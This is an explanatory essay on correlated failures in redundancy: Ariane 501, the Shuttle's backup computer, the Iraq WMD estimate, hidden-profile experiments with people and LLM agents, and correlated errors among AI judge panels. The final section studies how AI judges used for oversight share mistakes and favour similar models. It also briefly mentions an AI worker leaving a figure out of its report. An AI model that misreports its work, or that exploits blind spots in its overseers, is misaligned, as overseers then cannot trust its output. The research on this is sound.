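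The failure began about 30 seconds after lift-off:

1. The standby unit's alignment software tried to convert a value related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value was too large because Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4.
2. The standby unit shut down its processor, as its specification required after any such error.
3. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit shut down for the same reason. The main computer could not switch to the standby, which had already stopped.
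4. The active unit sent out diagnostic data about its failure. The main computer read this as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
5. The rocket turned so sharply that it began to break up, which triggered its self-destruct system.

The alignment result served no purpose after lift-off, so a wrong value would have done no harm if the units had kept running. Shutting down is a reasonable response to a random hardware fault, since a healthy standby can take over. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found that the Ariane programme had planned only for faults of this kind and had treated software as correct until shown to be faulty. On this flight, both units had healthy hardware and ran the same instructions, so the error that stopped one also stopped the other.

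### An assumption from Ariane 4

The developers had looked for possible overflows and found seven variables at risk. They protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80% of capacity. They believed the other three, including the one that failed, were physically limited or had a large safety margin.

This belief was true for Ariane 4 but not for Ariane 5. Several project partners had agreed to the decision, but the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had checked it against trajectory data. The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification. Their agreement was weak evidence for the belief because none of them seems to have consulted the data that could have disproved it. The source code did not record the reason for the decision, which made the assumption hard for outside reviewers to find.

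A standby with separately written software might have survived if its programmers had protected the conversion. But if they had worked from the same specification, they would not have been given the trajectory either, and their software would still have had to shut the processor down after an error.

A ground test with simulated signals from an Ariane 5 flight would have exposed the fault. The project had planned to include the real units in its simulations of whole flights, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead, partly because the units had supposedly passed all the necessary tests on their own. After the accident, investigators ran the real software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

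*Ariane 501* (1996), a European Space Agency press release, lists the corrections: alignment would stop after lift-off, a fault would no longer shut down the processor, and engineers would test the units with real trajectories. The list does not include different software for the standby unit.

### The beta-factor model

Engineers often use the beta-factor model to estimate how much protection a spare gives. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* explains that the model assigns a fixed share of each unit's failures, β, to causes that disable every unit in the group. If Q is the probability that one unit fails, the probability that two units both fail is

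βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. Suppose each unit fails 1% of the time and a tenth of these failures are shared. Shared causes then disable both units 0.1% of the time, and separate failures coincide 0.9% × 0.9% = 0.0081% of the time. The total is about 0.11%, compared with 0.01% if the units failed independently.

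Adding a third identical unit only lowers the probability that all of them fail from 0.108% to 0.1001%. More copies cannot bring it below 0.1%, just as more jurors cannot correct misleading evidence.

Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* lists shared software, designs, procedures and maintenance staff among the things that can make one cause affect several units. For a fault like Ariane 5's, β is effectively 1, because any flight that triggers it in one unit triggers it in the other. The β for all failures is lower because it also counts hardware faults that affect only one unit.

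Shared software faults also leave less time to react than shared hardware faults. Rausand gives the example of gas detectors in a damp room, which may fail for the same reason but a long time apart. Someone who notices the first failure might be able to protect the rest. Wyman and Johnson note in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* that hardware failures with a common cause are often spread out like this, but identical software can fail everywhere at once.

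β is hard to measure because joint failures are rare. Suppose a power plant's records show 90 occasions when one of two units failed and 5 when both did. If the staff always tested the two units together, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's method gives a β of 10%. If they tested the units at alternate times, it gives about 5%, because each test was a separate chance to find a shared fault. Records often omit which testing schedule the staff used.

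The model also assumes that a shared cause disables every unit, so it tends to overstate the risk for groups of more than about four. Rausand also points out that analysts usually hold Q fixed, so when a design change removes shared failures and lowers β, the formula wrongly adds the same number of independent failures.

### The Shuttle's fifth computer

The Shuttle's pilots had no mechanical link to its control surfaces, so they could not fly it without working computers. Four computers ran identical software during ascent and descent (Tomayko, *Computers in Spaceflight*, 1988). They waited for one another at set points in the program and compared results about six times a second. Because they ran the same software on the same data, a lasting difference suggested that one had failed, and the others could outvote it.

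NASA chose four computers because the Shuttle had to stay fully operational after one failure and return safely after a second, and a vote needs at least three. According to Tomayko, projections for aircraft with similar controls suggested three losses per million flights with three computers and four per billion with four. An improvement that large is possible only if the computers fail independently.

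The Shuttle's crew had to switch off a failed computer themselves, so that a fault in the shared software could not automatically shut down all four. Ariane 5's units lacked this protection.

The fifth computer was there in case the shared software failed. According to NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System*, NASA added it because a software error could affect all four computers and because the system that kept them in step was very complex. Humphrey and Price, in *Flight Software Fault Tolerance via the Backup Flight System*, estimate that testing every possible path through the main software would have taken more than 10,000 years of computer time. NASA thought a complete second version too expensive, so it chose a simpler backup that could only get the Shuttle to orbit or back to the ground.

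Such a backup can be useful even if it is less reliable than the main unit. The table extends the earlier example, in which the main unit fails 1% of the time. It assumes the different backup fails 5% of the time and shares no failures with the main unit.

| | Identical backup | Different backup |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 0.11% | 0.05% |
| Only one fails | 1.8% | 5.9% |

The different backup halves the risk of losing both units, and would still reduce that risk if the backup failed up to about 10.8% of the time. But it triples how often only one unit works, and each time someone has to work out which unit to trust. The table also overstates the different backup's benefit, because programs written separately from one specification still tend to fail together.

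### What the two systems still shared

The main and backup software had different operating systems. IBM wrote the main software in Houston, and Rockwell was responsible for the backup in California. But Garman (1981), who was deputy chief of NASA's Spacecraft Software Division, notes in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* that both used the same requirements, programming language, compiler and type of computer.

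A compiler translates the programmers' code into instructions for the computer, so a fault in it can introduce errors into programs that different teams wrote. In June 1983, days before a Shuttle flight, an IBM employee found a bug in the latest compiler. According to Tomayko, that compiler had already processed more than 200 pieces of flight software, all of which needed checking before the launch.

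The backup's developers also saved money by reusing test data from the main system. Chevers's *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes* describes a test in which the two systems' results closely matched but were both wrong. The error would not have had a major effect on the flight, but the backup team did more independent analysis afterwards.

During flight, the backup followed the main system by reading the data that the main system collected from the Shuttle's sensors. To keep errors from spreading, the backup sent no data to the main system. It compared the copies of the data sent by the four computers and checked that the values were reasonable. It also stopped reading from any data line on which the main system requested data at an unexpected time. If the main system failed, the astronauts could press a button to give the backup control, but they had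 to decide quickly because the backup could not follow the flight for long without new data.

### The launch attempt of 10 April 1981

About 20 minutes before the first scheduled launch, the backup would not synchronise with the main system. The main system had run without apparent trouble for almost 30 hours, so engineers suspected the backup. An hour or so later, IBM staff examined the main computers' memory and began to suspect their own software.

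Garman traces the fault to the way the four main computers got the time. They took it from the next task in a queue, which was always identical in all four, rather than from their own clocks. If one clock had read 2:59.999 and another 3:00.001, computers using them would have carried out an instruction for 3:00 at different moments. But the first computer to start up was supposed to find the queue empty and use its own clock.

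About two years before the launch, a software change had put an entry in the queue before the first computer checked the queue. A later change moved that entry's time slightly further into the future. The first computer then used this future time as the current time when it calculated when to begin its repeating tasks. There was a 1 in 67 chance that the start time would seem to have passed already, which would make the system begin one cycle late.

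This happened when engineers turned on the first computer for the launch. Nearly all the repeating tasks in all four computers then ran one cycle late. A few, including one that fetched commands from Mission Control, ran on time because they did not depend on the calculation. The backup treated their requests as one cycle early, so it stopped reading two of the four groups of data lines.

The queue kept the four computers on the same time, but it also gave them all the same error, so comparing them could not reveal it. Only the fifth computer showed that something was wrong, and a majority vote among the five would have overruled it.

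Testing was unlikely to find the fault. Most simulations skipped the full start-up to save money, and engineers would have needed about 46 full start-ups for an even chance of seeing it. Garman reports that it apparently occurred in a laboratory about four months earlier. Anyone who tried again would probably have seen a normal start-up and might have blamed the laboratory equipment.

Engineers could not restart the computers that day because the computers were helping to manage the fuelled Shuttle on the launch pad. A restart that night cleared the problem, and the Shuttle launched two days later. According to *The rise and fall of IBM's 4 Pi aerospace computers* (2026), four computers controlled most of the flight while the fifth stood ready. The engineers worked out the full cause about eight hours after launch.

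### The cost of a different backup

The backup had detected a real timing error, but Chevers reports that later analysis showed the mission could have flown safely with it. If the astronauts had engaged the backup, it would have ignored the mistimed data and corrected itself. Nobody knew this on launch day, so stopping was sensible, but the delay happened only because the backup could disagree with the primary computers.

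The backup also made the main software more complicated. The main system ran its most urgent task first and let others wait, while the backup gave each task a fixed time slot. To make the main system predictable enough for the backup to follow, programmers tied most of its repeating tasks to a common counter. They left a few out, including the one that fetched commands. Garman says leaving them out would have done no harm without the timing fault. The fault itself would probably have done little more than inconvenience people analysing the flight data if there had been no backup.

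Garman wrote in 1981 that people on the project still argued over whether the backup had made the Shuttle more reliable overall. He later told Tomayko that the backup "probably did more damage to the system as a whole". He thought the main system's developers were under less pressure once the crew's survival no longer depended on their software alone.

NASA had expected to remove the backup after the test flights but decided to keep it. Humphrey and Price explain that engineers were still finding errors in the main software even when they changed it little, and that NASA expected to keep making many changes. When Chevers described the system, no crew had ever needed the backup in flight, so there was no direct evidence of how well it would work in an emergency.

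## Iraq's weapons: many analysts, few sources

Analysts who work from the same reports can all make the same mistakes. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint statement of their views, on Iraq's weapons. It concluded that Iraq had biological weapons, was producing chemical ones and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, investigators from the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found that all three conclusions were wrong.

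Two official inquiries examined the estimate. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) drew on interviews with more than 200 people. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, reported in 2005 and covered Iraq in its *Case Study*. Both inquiries had access to the classified reports behind the estimate, so they could trace its claims to their sources.

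### One informant and a hundred reports

The estimate expressed "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, mainly because of reports that it made them in mobile factories. Almost all of these reports came from an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed the results to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which issued almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001.

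Three other informants supplied one report each. One withdrew his claim in October 2003. The DIA had declared another a fabricator in May 2002, five months before the estimate. The foreign service that passed on the third report would not identify its source. The estimate attributed the claim about mobile factories to multiple sources, which was literally true but hid how much the claim depended on one man.

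Nobody had properly checked Curveball. The DIA's human intelligence service saw its job as passing on reports and left the checking to analysts. The analysts could only judge whether his story was detailed, technically feasible and consistent with other information, and a well-informed liar could pass all three tests. Satellite images from 2001 showed a wall across the route he said the mobile factories used. Analysts suggested that the wall was temporary and that Iraq had put it up to deceive them.

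Some officers in the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) doubted Curveball. A representative of the foreign intelligence service had told one division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator. The chief passed this on but thought it unimportant, because he assumed the agencies had other good sources. At a meeting in December 2002, one of the chief's officers argued that nobody should rely on Curveball, but a CIA weapons analyst successfully defended him. The WMD Commission found no evidence that CIA leaders told Secretary of State Colin Powell about these doubts before he presented the claims to the United Nations in February 2003.

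Evidence from outside Curveball's reports eventually exposed him. His former supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the secret programme began. Travel records showed he was abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have been present at an accident that killed 12 workers. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall.

### How layering hid uncertainty

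Both inquiries criticised "layering", in which analysts base a new assessment on an earlier one without carrying over its uncertainty. The estimate said that Iraq might have up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons, a figure based mostly on Iraq's production capacity and gaps in its accounts of old stocks. It also said that Iraq had made much of the stockpile in the past year. Analysts inferred this from satellite images that seemed to show weapons moving between depots, but the movements were probably ordinary military logistics. The agencies had also more than doubled their satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites, and analysts who didn't know this may have mistaken the extra images for increased activity.

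An example shows how layering inflates confidence. Suppose analysts think it 70% likely that Iraq has mobile biological factories. They think chemical weapons are 80% likely if the factories exist and 20% likely if they don't. The overall probability of chemical weapons is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%. Analysts who treat the factories as fact will say 80%. If a third judgement depends on the chemical weapons in the same way, its probability is 57%, but analysts who treat the chemical weapons as fact will again say 80%.

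The biological assessment also influenced the chemical one. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the WMD Commission that he and his colleagues had been coming to believe that Iraq had little of a chemical programme. Curveball's reports changed their minds, because they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. His reports were not about chemical weapons, but they made the two assessments agree and share an error.

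### The dispute over the aluminium tubes

The nuclear judgement depended mostly on high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA and the DIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought they were for rockets, and the Iraq Survey Group later agreed with those experts.

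| | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear programme? |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, DIA and two other agencies | Yes | Yes, mainly because of the tubes |
| Department of Energy | Probably not | Yes, because of other evidence |
| State Department's intelligence bureau | Probably not | At most, to a limited extent |

Energy's experts had strong technical arguments. The tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick to make good centrifuges. Iraq would have needed at least 10,000 such centrifuges to make enough uranium for one bomb a year. The tubes also had exactly the same dimensions and material as the tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

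The CIA grew more confident in its view because specialists at the US Army's National Ground Intelligence Center thought the tubes very unsuitable for rockets, which looked like independent expert support. However, the Army's two main rocket analysts did not know the most important fact, the dimensions of Iraq's own rockets. The Department of Energy had published them in August 2001, but the analysts said they never received the report.

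The estimate reported that most agencies believed Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, which hid a contradiction between their reasons. The CIA and the DIA would not have reached that conclusion without the tubes, while the Department of Energy rejected the tubes as evidence and relied on weaker evidence that the others thought insufficient. If Energy was right about the tubes and the CIA was right about the rest, there was no good case for the conclusion. A shared store that recorded only each agency's conclusion would hide the same kind of contradiction.

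The Department of Energy's other evidence included reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. These reports came from forged documents, one of which referred to 7 July 2000 as a Wednesday when it was a Friday. The CIA did not examine the documents closely for months, but the International Atomic Energy Agency recognised them as forgeries as soon as it reviewed them.

### Shared evidence, shared assumptions and pressure

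Shared evidence best explains the biological error, since almost all of the evidence led back to Curveball. It explains the dispute over the tubes less well, because agencies that examined the same tubes reached opposite conclusions. The majority's mistake about the tubes came largely from a tendency to treat missing evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding something. The agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War and were afraid of doing so again. But a search is more likely to find nothing when there is nothing to find, so each failed search should have made them at least slightly less confident.

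Other countries' intelligence services also believed that Iraq had banned weapons. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the services exchanged reports and analysis without always identifying the sources. A country could then receive the same claim from several services and mistake the repetition for independent confirmation. American analysts often could not tell from CIA reports whether similar claims came from several informants or from one.

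Political pressure is another possible explanation. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argues that the sudden change between earlier assessments and the October 2002 estimate suggests but does not prove undue influence. The WMD Commission found no evidence of such pressure, and every analyst it asked denied changing a judgement because of it. Their denials are not conclusive, because analysts might not notice or admit that they had given way. The timing is better evidence against pressure, at least for biological weapons, because the agencies began raising their assessment in 2000, before President George W. Bush took office.

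There are some signs of a subtler influence. The Energy Department's representative denied that anyone had pressed the department to agree, but conceded that it "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq wasn't rebuilding. Analysts also said they leaned towards the worst case because US troops might soon face whatever weapons Iraq had. That may be sensible when planning for a war, but the estimate did not mention it.

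Even an ideal reading of the evidence might have been wrong, as with Dietrich and List's jurors. Only a handful of Saddam Hussein's advisers knew about some of his decisions to give up the weapons, and his government kept obstructing inspectors. The WMD Commission therefore accepted that suspicion was reasonable, and mainly blamed the agencies for being far too certain and for not revealing how little evidence they had.

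### Groupthink and its critics

The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded, in findings reprinted by OnTheIssues, that "group think" led analysts, collectors and managers to treat ambiguous evidence as conclusive and to ignore or play down evidence against the existence of the weapons programmes. The term comes from the psychologist Irving Janis, who used it in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) to explain decisions such as the failed US-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. He argued that members of a close-knit group may care more about staying unanimous than about judging their options realistically.

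Janis thought groupthink was most likely when a cohesive group is cut off from outside opinion, its leader promotes a favourite option, and it has no set procedure for weighing alternatives. Similar backgrounds, outside threats and recent failures add to the risk. He listed eight symptoms. Members believe that the group is invulnerable and morally right, explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They also keep their doubts to themselves, assume that everyone agrees, put pressure on dissenters and shield the group from unwelcome information.

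Some of this fits the Iraq case. The agencies remembered a recent failure, faced what they saw as a serious threat and explained away the thickness of the tubes' walls. But they were large, separate organisations rather than one close-knit group, and they knew they disagreed. The Department of Energy and the CIA argued about the tubes for more than a year, and the estimate included the dissents. The WMD Commission also used "groupthink" for foreign services that shared reports, but this is a different process from Janis's, because a shared false report can mislead people who have never met and feel no loyalty to one another.

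Later research gave Janis's theory only limited support. In a 1998 review, *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, James Esser found that the theory had inspired useful ideas but few tests. Cohesion was central to the theory, but laboratory studies did not consistently find that cohesive groups made worse decisions. Leaders who pushed their own preference did tend to limit discussion. In another review that year, Marlene Turner and Anthony Pratkanis concluded that studies rarely found the full pattern of conditions and symptoms. People may sometimes suppress doubts to preserve agreement, but a group's shared error is poor evidence that its members did so.

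### Facts that only one member knows

Research on "hidden profiles" offers another explanation for bad group decisions. In a hidden profile, the facts that everyone knows favour a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by combining facts that individual members hold. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced these experiments in 1985, when they asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. When many of that candidate's good points were divided among the members, fewer than a quarter did.

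Groups can fail in this way without any pressure to conform. Suppose each of four members independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact known to only one member then has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact known to all four has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴), because it is left out only if nobody mentions it. Stasser and Titus used this kind of calculation to explain why discussions concentrate on what everyone already knows.

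In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups with hidden profiles were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members had full information. Groups also mentioned far more of the common information than of the unique information, by about two standard deviations.

The Iraq case contained hidden profiles as well as shared evidence. A DIA official who helped check Powell's speech knew that one informant was a fabricator, but did not know that the speech used that informant's claim. The DIA had never attached its warning to the original report, so the others checking the speech could not see it. The Energy Department's measurements of Iraq's rockets did not reach the Army's rocket analysts. A shared record linking each claim to its source could have helped in both cases, although circulating Curveball's reports more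 widely would only have spread his error.

### Hidden profiles with AI agents

In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) repeated these experiments with AI agents. Their test, HiddenBench, first appeared in 2025 and has 65 tasks. They designed three, adapted five from studies of people and had GPT-4.1 generate the rest.

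In one task, four agents must choose where to evacuate a village. They all know about a bridge to West City, a tunnel to East Town, and a road and walking trails to North Hill. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the trails. Each agent has one further fact:

- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A large fire has blocked the truck.

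The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel, which leaves the road to North Hill. No agent can work this out alone, and nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

Across 15 models, agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. Random guessing would score up to 33%, since each task has at least three options. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best after discussion, at 67.1%, but scored 98.1% when it had all the facts. People had the same difficulty on three of the tasks. Their accuracy rose from 12.5% to 38.5% after a 15-minute group chat, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start.

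The researchers tried several remedies with groups of four GPT-4.1 agents on those three tasks.

| Arrangement | Agents correct after discussion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 23.3% |
| Telling agents that their information differs | 36.7% |
| Telling agents to share all their information | 46.7% |
| Having another agent summarise each round | 10.0% |
| Making agents reveal every fact in the first round | 96.7% |

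The last result shows that the agents could combine the facts once they had them. The summaries didn't help, presumably because they could repeat only what agents had already said. Longer discussions didn't help either, as accuracy fell from 23.3% after 15 rounds to 13.3% after 20. These results support giving agents a common record, provided that they enter the facts they think unimportant as well as those that support their conclusions. A worker that leaves a figure out of its report, as in the due-diligence experiment, creates the same problem.

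HiddenBench probably exaggerates how often real teams fail in this way. Li, Naito and Shirado kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 usually failed it with partial information and succeeded with full information. They also asked agents to keep each message to one or two sentences, which discourages them from listing everything they know. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. All the facts in the tasks were true, so the test does not cover cases where one agent's private fact comes from someone like Curveball.

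Sharing information may not be enough in larger tasks. *SILO-BENCH* (2026) tests agents on calculations that combine data from many places. The agents communicated actively but often failed, and no team of more than 50 agents solved any of the hardest tasks. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) interprets this as a failure to integrate information the agents had already exchanged. HiddenBench involves only a few short facts, which are much easier to combine.

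*Consilience* (2026) argues that a team needs something to manage its discussion and decide when to ask for missing evidence, challenge a weak conclusion or stop. The team might then not have to send every fact to every agent, but the manager would have to suspect that something was missing.

### When people see one another's estimates

People who pool facts usually learn one another's opinions too. Jan Lorenz and colleagues studied the effect of opinions alone in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). They asked 144 students factual questions with numerical answers, and let some of them revise their estimates after seeing other people's. The estimates moved closer together and the students became more confident, but the group's combined estimate did not become more accurate.

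Krogh and Vedelsby's equation shows how this affects individual errors. If the three estimates in the earlier delivery example each move halfway towards their mean of 11 days, they become 9.5, 11 and 12.5. The mean is still one day off, but the average individual squared error falls from 7 to 2.5. The spread of the estimates also falls, from 6 to 1.5, so an observer has less warning that some of them are wrong.

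Simon Farrell made a similar reply in 2011, using the same data to point out that social influence had made individual estimates more accurate. Lorenz's team answered that individual improvement could still harm the group, since a narrow range of confident answers can mislead anyone who relies on it. The two positions are compatible, because seeing the average helps someone who has to act on their own estimate but not someone who was going to average the estimates anyway.

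Later work found that a group's average can also improve. In 2017 Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola reported experiments in which people saw the estimates of a few others in a network. When everyone had equal influence, the average became more accurate, because people with better estimates tended to revise them less. When one person was at the centre of the network, the group moved towards that person's estimate, whether it was good or bad. A shared store with one dominant source, such as Curveball, resembles the network with one person at its centre.

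### Assigned and genuine dissent

One way to counter early agreement is to appoint a devil's advocate, someone who argues against the group regardless of their own view. The WMD Commission recommended contrarian teams of analysts with licence to be "troublesome", though it warned they would be only a partial solution. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared assigned and genuine dissent in experiments published in 2001. People who faced a genuine dissenter produced more and better solutions than those who faced a devil's advocate. In one study, a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for their original view.

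Assigned dissent did help the AI agents. When Li, Naito and Shirado told one of four GPT-4.1 agents to act as an adversary, accuracy rose from 23.3% to 49.2%. Part of this gain came before any discussion. Groups made up entirely of adversaries started out right about 34% of the time, compared with less than 1% for ordinary groups, probably because the instruction led adversaries to reject the obvious wrong answer. Discussion also helped more when there was one adversary, raising accuracy by 39 percentage points, compared with 22.5 points when there was none. With three adversaries, accuracy fell back to 24.2%.

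The first impression was wrong in every task by design, which favours any agent that argues against it. A contrarian could do harm where the first impression is usually right, as happened with the models that Xu and colleagues trained only to resist group pressure.

The agencies already had experts who dissented on the tubes. A CIA officer also suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, so that analysts could compare them with the tubes. The CIA turned the request down in September 2002 because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges.

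## Panels of AI judges that make the same mistakes

The analysts who misjudged Iraq's weapons had read many of the same reports, but AI models can share errors even when they consult no common source, because developers train them on similar text with similar methods. This matters when people use models to check other models. An AI judge is a model that grades another system's output, and a panel of judges votes on the grade. People often build panels from several companies' models, hoping they will make different mistakes.

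### Different models, the same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this hope with data from two public leaderboards. (They are a different group from the Kim and colleagues who compared team designs.) One, run by the company Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and the other, Stanford's Helm, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two picked the same wrong option on questions both got wrong.

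When two models both answer a Helm question wrong, they have three wrong options to choose from, so they would agree a third of the time by chance. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average pair agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. This agreement rate differs from the correlation in the formula for effective votes, which measures whether models fail on the same questions, regardless of which wrong answers they give. Agreement on the same wrong answer matters because it lets that answer win a vote.

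Choosing models from different companies reduces shared mistakes only slightly. On Helm, pairs of models from the same company agreed about two percentage points more often, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised agreement by about five points. More accurate models therefore tend to make the same mistakes even when different companies built them. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed.

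To see how this affects judging, the researchers used the most accurate model from each company as a judge and counted other models' answers as right if they matched the judge's. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of questions, a weaker model is right on 60%, and both are wrong on 15%. Both are then right on 55%. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss, the judge also accepts wrong answers on 9% of all questions, so the model scores 64% instead of 60%. If they agreed on those questions only at the chance rate of one third, the model would score 60%. Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a right answer as wrong whenever its own answer is wrong.

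Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random. Employers would want some of this agreement, since good judges should all reject an unsuitable applicant. But if the models make the same mistake about a suitable applicant, few employers will interview that person.

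### A similarity measure that corrects for accuracy

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore proposed a measure that subtracts the agreement one would expect from accuracy alone:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

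Chance agreement is how often two models with given accuracies would agree if they erred independently and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A similarity of 0 means the models agree no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agree.

For example, suppose two models agree on 75% of questions with four options. If each is right 80% of the time, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or about 65%, and their similarity is 0.28. If each is right only 60% of the time, chance agreement is about 41% and their similarity is 0.57. Both pairs agree equally often, but the less accurate pair has far more errors in common. The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so it distinguishes a model that is 99% sure of an answer from one that is only 51% sure.

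Goel and colleagues used the measure to study AI oversight, meaning the use of models to evaluate or train other models. Nine judges, working without an answer key, marked free-text answers from 39 models and gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. A judge from the Qwen family passed 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Accuracy explains part of the pattern, because more accurate models are also more similar to a good judge. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Using a judge from another company is therefore not enough to prevent favouritism.

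Differences between models also helped in training. The researchers had weak models label examples and trained stronger models on the labels. The stronger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5% and exceeded that of the weak models. The gains were larger on tasks where the weak and strong models had initially made different mistakes, presumably because each had learned things the other had not.

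The researchers then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. This worries Goel and colleagues because people will rely more on AI oversight as models' mistakes become harder for people to spot, and AI overseers may be most likely to miss those mistakes at that same point. These findings are correlations, and the researchers note that showing cause would require a way to make a model less similar to others without making it worse.

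### Nine judges and about two votes

Kohli measured how much such similarity costs a panel. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged 1,000 pairs of sentences. They had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the effective number of votes was

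9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the effective number of independent judges above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* notes that the formula applies directly to averaged errors only if every judge's errors have the same variance. That is nearly true here, since their error rates ranged only from 28% to 36%.

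The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was right on 290 (90.9%) and wrong on 29.

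Kohli tried several remedies. Rewording the instructions and adding randomness made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.456. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel to 1.93 effective votes, partly because it had fewer members and partly because the best judges tended to fail on the same items. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, with one exception. That method was unstable, doing better on one test but worse than a plain majority vote on another.

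Other panels have also been worth fewer independent judges than they contained. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, and they shared errors even across different model families, prompt styles and training seeds. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 model-prompt combinations to check labels for online shops. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, which made them worth about 2.6 independent votes.

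The *SynthAVE* panel nevertheless beat each of its members. A low effective number of votes means that most of the panel is redundant, but the remaining differences can still be useful. Kohli's panel, by contrast, lost to its best judge on three of four tests, by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. However, finding out which judge is best requires questions with known answers.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

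The difference between beating the best model and beating a typical one matters in a larger comparison from October 2026. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. The models could not search the internet.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Average model | 74.6% |
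| Majority of 15 models | 84.3% |
| Best single model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |
| At least one model right | 98.4% |

Fifteen independent models with the same accuracies would have produced a correct majority at least 98% of the time. Manrique and colleagues found that when models missed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That figure may overstate the problem if it includes questions that only one model missed, since a single wrong answer would count as full agreement. The models' answers also grouped more by ability than by company. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5.

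The majority vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored almost ten points above the average model. It would therefore have helped a lawyer who did not know which model to trust, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help. It did worse than the best four models because weaker models could outvote them.

The 98.4% figure doesn't show that the models collectively knew the answers but failed to combine them. If 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

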